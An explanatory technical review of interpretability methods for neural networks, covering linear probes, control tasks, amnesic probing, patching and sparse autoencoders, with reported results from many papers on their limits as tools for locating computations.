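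A steep rise can still be a good reason to investigate a layer. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?* examined Maia-3, a chess model that imitates human players, for signs of knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. The signal for such moves appeared abruptly after the attention block of layer 5. Later posts in the series focused on one attention head there, and causal tests at first seemed to confirm that it detected forks. But *Fork around and find out part 3* reports that purpose-built tests overturned this interpretation, and that the head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves. The steep rise had led the researchers to a component involved in knight moves, but they had misidentified its function.

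### Control tasks

Much of the early criticism concerned the probe, which can learn a task from almost any activations that preserve the input if it has enough parameters and training data, even when the network has computed nothing relevant to the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, it gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English would lead a network to represent these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised the tag for each word. The paper defines *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

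The experiments tested ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. The untrained network took ELMo's word vectors as input, but its later weights were random. Figures below are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
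| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but those with a hidden layer also learn nearly all the random tags. A linear probe learns fewer of the random tags, though it still gets 71% of them right. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

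The comparison between layers matters more for locating the computation. The probe is slightly more accurate on layer 1 but clearly more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suspect that layer 1 makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut, since most words are usually used as the same part of speech each time they appear. They leave open which layer represents part of speech better. Higher selectivity doesn't settle this, because it can also rise when a layer makes word identity harder to read without representing grammar any better.

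Other researchers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has a single random tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that one can game either accuracy or simplicity alone, and that probing should trade one off against the other. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). They are a reasonable check on memorisation, but even a perfectly selective probe could detect information that the network never uses.

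### Information that the network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. They trained a comparison network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

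A probe for tense, tested on sentences in both tenses, was 82.8% accurate on one of the past-only networks and 82.9% accurate on its comparison network. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%, but the two networks still hardly differed.

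These probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the percentages don't carry over to linear probes. The near-equality is harder to dismiss, because the same kind of probe was used on both networks, and the words that revealed the answer in the test sentences had not appeared in the probe's training data. In another experiment, with artificial strings, the task depended only on each string's first letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe identified which strings contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information that training doesn't push it to discard.

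One can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the network's activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the directions in its weight matrix *W* from the activations by replacing each activation *h* with *Ph*, where *P* is a projection and *WP* = 0. A new probe may still be able to predict the property from what remains, so they repeated both steps until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

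The results below are for the last layer, with input that includes the word BERT has to predict. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
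| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe can find the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information doesn't hurt BERT's word prediction at all. Erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by about 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for erasing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample. The result for syntactic dependencies is hard to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 activation dimensions at random was nearly as damaging as erasing the dependency information.

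"Unused" here means unused after the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier, and with the target word masked, erasing them in some middle layers reduced accuracy somewhat. The same experiments compare the layers where probes can read a property with the layers where erasing it does harm. For masked words, erasing part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probes exceeded 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasure did the most harm at layer 11. A researcher relying on probe accuracy alone would have missed the layers around layer 3 when the word was masked, and would have had no basis for choosing a layer when it was visible.

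Amnesic probing erases only what a linear probe can find, so later layers sometimes recover the property. It can also erase correlated properties. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by supplying the erased labels again and retraining the word-prediction layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy returned to 97.3%, so the loss of that property could account for the damage to word prediction. With dependency relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%. They advise caution about interpreting the results causally. The results are better evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read than that it processes grammar in any one layer.

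### When random features are enough

Even a probe limited to a weighted sum can mislead if the network happens to compute the nonlinear functions the probe can't. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this can happen even in a network that has learned nothing. Their argument uses random features, which are fixed nonlinear functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum.

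Suppose a property *z*(*x*) varies smoothly enough with the input *x* that one can write it as a weighted average over all the functions in such a family. A network with *d* random features has a sample of these functions. Averaging the sample with the same weights gives an estimate of *z*(*x*), just as polling *d* people gives an estimate of a national average, and this estimate is a linear function of the activation. For *k* properties together, the expected squared error is at most

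*kK*²*R*²/*d*,

where *K* limits the size of any one feature's output and *R* measures how complicated the properties are relative to the family. Doubling the width halves the bound. With enough random features, then, a good linear readout exists for almost any smooth property. How many are enough depends on *R*, which can be large, so whether real networks are wide enough is an empirical matter.

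A probe can be highly accurate in two different cases. The property may account for most of the variation in the activations, or the activations may mix many properties, of which this is one that a weighted sum can extract. Kutluozen and colleagues, who call the first case a linear world model, propose three further measurements to distinguish the two.

*Reverse predictivity* swaps the roles, predicting the activation from the properties. It is

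*R*²(reverse) = 1 − E‖*h* − *Wz* − *μ*‖² / E‖*h* − E*h*‖²,

with the best-fitting *W* and *μ*. Imagine an activation with 1,000 coordinates of equal variance, of which two are the properties of interest and 998 have nothing to do with them. A probe recovers both properties perfectly, but the properties account for only 0.2% of the activation's variance. Reverse predictivity also has a ceiling, because *r* independent properties can't explain more variance than the *r* directions along which the activations vary most (the leading principal components). *Spectral concentration* rescales those *r* components to equal variance and measures how much of them is a linear function of the properties. The last test is transfer, in which researchers train the probe under one condition and test it under another.

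Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the underlying variables. They drew two random numbers, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a small network. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained others, together with a linear readout, to report the two numbers. At a width of 1,024, the trained networks had a forward *R*² of 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their reverse *R*² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. Untrained networks reached a forward *R*² of nearly 1 at a width of about 100, but their reverse *R*² levelled off near 0.2. The proposed explanation for the effect of weight decay is that reading a number from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, so the penalty favours networks in which the numbers account for more of the variance.

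The tests on pretrained models used cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. The properties were the 12 position coordinates of these six figures. Each layout came in two drawing styles. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, an image transformer trained without labels, with an untrained copy and a shrunken version of the raw image.

| Measurement | Pretrained | Untrained | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
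| Forward *R*² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Reverse *R*² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | – |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 | – |

Five other pretrained transformers also had a higher reverse *R*² than their untrained copies. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28 to 36% of their ceiling and untrained ones reached 7 to 11%. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure well beyond random features but leaves the models far from linear world models. The gap doesn't close as models get larger. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest they tested, the forward *R*² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and the reverse *R*² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

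The untrained network shows that a probe can succeed on random features, but only to a limited extent at practical widths. For example, the untrained network was much worse than the pretrained one at locating the small animals. Its score rose from 0.33 to 0.66 when the researchers tuned the penalty on the probe's weights to the data, so a comparison with an untrained network can mislead if both probes use the same default penalty.

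The raw-pixel results are the biggest problem for using linear probes to locate a computation. A probe recovers the positions almost perfectly from the pixels, before the first layer, probably because each character moves within its own fixed strip of the picture. Recovering them from layer 6 or layer 12 is therefore no evidence that either layer computed them. The pixels also have a higher reverse score than the pretrained model, relative to the ceiling, so a high reverse score doesn't prove learning. On dSprites, a set of images of single shapes, the untrained network's reverse *R*² was 0.61 and the pretrained one's only 0.09. A few simple properties account for much of the variation in images of one object on a plain background, and an untrained network that changes the image little preserves this structure.

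A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but it doesn't show that the network ignores those properties. The simulated networks trained without weight decay had a reverse *R*² of 0.78 and output both numbers perfectly, and a readout can in principle rely on a direction with very little variance. Low reverse predictivity is therefore good evidence against the claim that a model organises its inputs mainly along the probed directions, but only indirect evidence about what the model uses. Kutluozen and colleagues expect that interventions along directions that fail their tests will work on familiar inputs and degrade on unfamiliar ones. They haven't tested this, and all their pretrained models are vision models.

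### A probe, a patch and a placebo

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) combined a linear probe with an intervention on a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without searching ahead. The probe detected absolute pins, in which a piece may not move because doing so would expose its own king to attack. It performed well above three baselines: a plain encoding of the board, an untrained copy of the model, and random labels. Patching along the pin direction, using the difference between average activations, then changed the model's prediction of how good a position was.

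By this point, the study had found what many researchers would accept as a located representation. It then tested a placebo direction for a broader concept, a bishop, rook or queen standing in line with a king, whether or not it pins anything. At the same magnitude, this direction had a larger effect than the pin direction, although the two were nearly at right angles. Pins require such an alignment, so it is unsurprising that the broader concept affects the model's output. But the comparison means that a change in output is not enough to show that the model uses its representation of pins. A random direction would have been too easy a control because it has no connection with chess.

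The effect of the patch also depended on which output was measured. The model sorts its evaluations into ranges, and the patch often moved the prediction from one range to another but rarely changed the recommended move, possibly because it shifted the scores of all moves by similar amounts. The probe worked best at a different layer from the one where patching had the most effect, both in this model and in a version with 9 million parameters. This agrees with the BERT results. Information can stay readable in the residual stream after the network has finished using it, and patching it at that point is too late to affect the output.

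Probe directions can still work as controls. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to steer four language models towards ten topics, such as coffee or chess. The methods they compared, including probes, allowed some control, but how well they worked varied between topics and models. Probe directions did worse than the logit lens, which reads activations through the model's own output matrix, and the researchers think the probes had probably learned spurious correlations. However, the topics were specific words or phrases, which suits the logit lens because its features are the tokens of the vocabulary.

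### What the defence of simple probes covers

Defenders of linear probes reply that a weighted sum can compute very little, so whatever it finds must already be present in an accessible form. Results from Othello-GPT support this. Linear probes failed when the pieces were labeled "black" and "white" but succeeded when they were labeled "mine" and "theirs", which is evidence about how the network represents the board. A more flexible probe would have made this difference harder to detect. Researchers can limit the probe further, for instance by letting it read only a few neurons.

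The defence applies only to the probe itself. A linear probe can't combine "mine" with "Black to move", but an untrained layer before it might do so by chance, and the input may already contain the property in linear form. Researchers can check both possibilities by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input. If the probe does clearly better on the trained network than on either of these, training has made the property more accessible, but the comparison doesn't show whether a later component reads it.

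Elazar and colleagues also write that a model can't use information that a probe can't predict better than chance. This claim is too strong for a linear probe, since later nonlinear layers may use information that the probe misses.

A second defence is that many people who train probes aren't trying to locate a computation. Ravichander and colleagues make this point about sentence vectors that another system will use, where it matters which information the vectors contain but not how it got there. The same is true of monitoring, although a probe used for monitoring also has to keep working when conditions change. In the cartoon scenes, the predictions of probes trained on another set of DINOv3's activations had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions in the style used for training, but only 0.65 in the other style, even though the layout of people and animals was the same.

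## Sparse autoencoder features as candidate parts

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find parts of a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for. But its training doesn't depend on what the network does with an activation, so each feature it finds is only a candidate part.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Researchers run a network on a large body of text, save the activations *h* at one place, often the residual stream after a particular layer, and train an SAE on them. The encoder turns *h* into a long list of numbers *f*, and the decoder uses that list to build an approximation *ĥ*:

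*f* = *σ*(*Vh* + *c*),

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*.

Training sets the matrix *V*, the vectors *c* and *b*, and the unit-length directions *d*. The number of features, *m*, is the dictionary size, and it is usually many times the number of dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

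The function *σ* makes most of the numbers in *f* zero. In the original design it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the feature activations smaller. The penalty also shrinks features that should be strongly active. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the *k* highest encoder scores on each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so some inputs get more features than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

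Suppose the activation is *h* = (3.2, 3.9), the three feature directions are *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and *k* = 1. If the encoder scores each feature by projecting *h* onto its direction, the scores are 3.2, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04. The encoder keeps only the third feature, and the decoder returns 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03).

The SAE error term is the difference *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, here about (0.18, −0.13). Adding it to *ĥ* gives *h* exactly. A researcher can then ablate one feature by subtracting its term *fᵢdᵢ* and leave *e* in place, so that the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't disturb the network. But any part of the mechanism that lies in *e* keeps working and is missing from the list of features.

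In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested whether the error term holds information that GPT-2 Small needs to choose between "Mary" and "John". They replaced the activations of groups of attention heads with their average plus the error term. If the error term holds such information, the model should keep more of its preference for the right name than it does with the average alone.

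The error term contains structure as well as noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily capture what a smaller one missed.

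### Cheap descriptions and real computations

Suppose in the small example one part of the network added 3.2 units of *d*₁, another added 3.9 units of *d*₂, and later layers used the two separately. The network's parts are then features 1 and 2, but the SAE uses feature 3. An L1 penalty can lead to the same result. With *λ* = 0.1, the exact description has a loss of 0.1 × (3.2 + 3.9) = 0.71, while the single feature has a loss of 0.55, of which 0.05 comes from its error and 0.50 from the penalty on its strength. The loss has no term for how the network produced the activation or will use it.

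The loss also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with the direction's importance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case in which SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. The paper calls the variance in the other directions content variance, and the SAEs left 33.0% of it unexplained. They still did better than principal components with the same number of active coefficients, so they had learned something about the content, though far less than one would infer from the 99.96% figure.

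As one proposed remedy, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) changes the training goal for SAEs, scoring their reconstructions by how they affect the network's output. This rewards features that matter to later layers, but a dictionary can preserve the output without dividing the computation as the network does.

Ordinary SAEs can also find useful parts. On the Mary-and-John task, Makelov and colleagues compared them with dictionaries built from known attributes, such as which name comes first. With some SAEs trained on sentences from the task, the researchers could edit these attributes about as well as with the purpose-built dictionaries. Even so, the SAEs tended to split what looked like a single concept across many features.

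### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features replace one broad feature, typically as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues recount an early example, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one SAE had two features for words beginning with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. They detect splits by training a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count a split. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's positives that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it catches.

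Splitting does little harm once a researcher notices it, since the pieces can be grouped together. Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the model can output the word's first letter and a linear probe can recover it from the activation. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly as 6510 does when active, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Ablating 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, and the effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the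 feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to merge two features when one never occurs without the other. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, and that each is present with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature pointing halfway between the directions reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Because "short" always starts with S, the merger doesn't damage any other reconstruction. In a TopK SAE, it frees one of the *k* places for active features.

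Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all four. When the second could occur only alongside the first, the SAE's feature for the first did not activate when the second was present, and the direction for the second became a mixture of both.

Absorption can make ablation results misleading. The network may handle "short" just as it handles other S words, even though the SAE represents it differently. Someone who ablates feature 6510 and sees no effect on "short" might then wrongly conclude that the network has a backup mechanism.

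The researchers measured how common absorption is by counting words for which the probe identifies the letter correctly, every main feature for that letter is inactive, and one other feature, aligned with the probe, has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low because it misses absorption by several features at once. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to another position.

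Several proposed changes to sparse autoencoders allow for hierarchies among concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns features in a hierarchical structure, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with subspaces. Both measure absorption with the first-letter task, and the second also uses families of concepts. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could also be used to discover hierarchies, since it leaves a mismatch between a feature's encoder and its decoder.

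### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs found a network's own parts, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and enlarging it further should change little. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. In an SAE with 1,536 features, they found 657 that had no match in a 768-feature SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of about 0.3. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed.

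A different problem with larger dictionaries is that they can learn combinations of concepts as single features. Six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, are enough to describe every coloured shape, using two at a time. A larger SAE can instead learn nine features such as "blue square" and need only one at a time. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large one. It represented each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions. The parts of the "Einstein" feature included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

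The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the "Einstein" feature may contain something that its pieces don't. There is still good evidence that SAE features can be divided. Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, but the number of SAE features in a mechanism then depends partly on the researcher's choice of dictionary.

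### Different seeds, different features

Even SAEs of the same size learn different features when training starts from different random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

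Many of the unmatched features had clear descriptions that predicted well when the features would be active, so any one training run probably misses some interpretable features. Overlap between runs fell as the dictionary or *k* grew, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features fail to reappear. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and responded more to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, against 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features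 damaged reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

This makes seed dependence less worrying for common features. It is less reassuring about rare behaviours, because a feature that matters on only a few inputs hardly affects an average. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs span similar subspaces, which suggests that each SAE divides the same region of activation space differently. But by their measure, that region's effective dimension is around 60% of the whole space's, so identifying the region would not narrow the search for a mechanism much. More practically, they propose pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new SAE from the features that reappear most often. The resulting dictionaries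 were more stable and reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones.

### Random networks and random directions

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features are interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to untrained networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description from texts that activated the feature, then used that description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature.

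The scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model and were better separated in the smallest ones. In a control that gave every token fresh random noise as its starting vector, scores were near chance, so the method does give low scores when there is nothing to describe. One possible explanation for the overlap is that language is itself sparse, since most words occur rarely, and a random network preserves enough of this structure for an SAE to find. In the trained networks, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the randomised ones they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

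A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the automatic scoring. Paulo and Belrose (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores mix the quality of a description with the interpretability of the feature. Better scoring might well distinguish trained from untrained networks. The result still matters for locating mechanisms because it shows that a clearly described feature can reflect a property of the text rather than anything the network learned in training.

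The problem also occurs outside language models. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) trained SAEs on a physics network and, as controls, on an untrained copy and on shuffled activations. Standard SAE scores again did not distinguish the trained network from the controls. The study therefore tests whether each feature, compared with these controls, has a causal effect, agrees with known physical quantities and reappears across seeds. These tests are a better standard for a candidate part than those scores.

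Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

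The experiments on real activations used three restricted SAEs. One had decoder directions frozen at random values, and another had a frozen random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with random directions drawn uniformly. The probe columns give the accuracy of classifiers that read only the one or five most informative features.

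| SAE | Explained variance | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as high as the trained one on automatic interpretability (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that existing tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

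The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, though. The editing test tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The score averages success at both, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.56 is much closer to 0.5 than to 0.72. At layer 19, even the trained SAE got only 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish anything at that layer. The soft-frozen directions also aren't very random. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a direction learned from the data, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the minimum similarity with the starting point to 0.95 leaves room for only about 0.3, and the editing score then fell to 0.68. That is still surprisingly high, so the directions' freedom to move doesn't fully explain the soft-frozen scores.

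Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that narrower reading. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reaches a similar conclusion about SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of its measures failed several checks, and others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### The budget of *k* features

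On artificial data in which all the true directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them with *k* set to 20, the average number present per input. In a language model, nobody knows the right number, and it may vary between inputs.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how dictionary size and *k* affect a feature's sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text remains active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 cut the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing *k* by reconstruction error would have selected the SAEs whose rare features were least sensitive.

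The cause seems to be that many features score close to the cut-off. With *k* = 128, the scores ranked 128th and 129th differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs. Slightly rewording a sentence can then change the ranking enough to deactivate a feature, even though the meaning stays the same. In one case, a feature ranked 128th on the original text fell to 155th on the paraphrase. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

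Huang and colleagues propose adding a training penalty for the SAE when features active on a text don't rank above their nearest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

These figures need caution. A paraphrase changes the wording, so a feature for a particular word should sometimes become inactive. The researchers also measured sensitivity on activations averaged over all the tokens in a text, whereas the SAEs were trained to reconstruct single-token activations. And "rare" here means active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs, which leaves out the rarest features. Even so, an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is gone. The same caution will apply to keeping only the top *k* neurons of the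 model itself.

### New combinations of concepts

An SAE can also learn which concepts usually occur together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested this with artificial activations that contained more concepts than dimensions. In a simple version, concept 1 appears with concept 2 during training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together until the test. A feature that tracks concept 2 can then look like a detector of concept 1 during training but fail on the new pair.

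SAE features were not consistently better than a probe on the raw activations at recognising a concept in new combinations. The encoder seemed a likely cause, because it has to produce *f* in a single step, using rules fitted to the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced it with an algorithm called FISTA, which starts from zero and adjusts *f* repeatedly for each activation, trading reconstruction error against an L1 penalty. Given the true directions, this method was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. Given the directions that the SAE had learned, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, so most of the problem was in the learned directions.

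Their alternative is an older form of dictionary learning that alternates between solving for *f* and improving the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With several thousand concepts, it also failed to learn good directions.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a classifier using this older method's features averaged 95.8% on eight text-classification tasks, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. None of these tasks tested combinations of concepts that were held out of training, and no public benchmark for natural text does. It is therefore unknown whether SAEs for language models fail in the same way as the artificial ones.

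## Choosing the features that drive a behaviour

Even a good SAE leaves a researcher with thousands of features and no indication of which ones produce the behaviour under study. Researchers mostly look for features whose activations vary with the behaviour, then steer or ablate the highest-ranked ones as if these had caused it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that observed activations can't in general justify this causal assumption, and they measured how wrong it can be.

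### Ranking by association

To find features for positive sentiment, for example, a researcher runs the model on positive and negative texts and compares the SAE's activations. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared four ways of scoring features: the difference in their average activation, the difference in how often they are active, both together, and the mutual information between their activations and the model's behaviour. The researcher then combines the directions of the *k* highest-scoring features in a weighted sum, called a steering vector, and adds it to the model's activations to push its output towards the concept.

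A high score does not necessarily mean that a feature strongly influences the output. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original top 100, so within that range the ranking is a poor guide to which features to use. Raising the number of features, *k*, from 100 to 1,500 increased success rates at first, but they then levelled off or fell.

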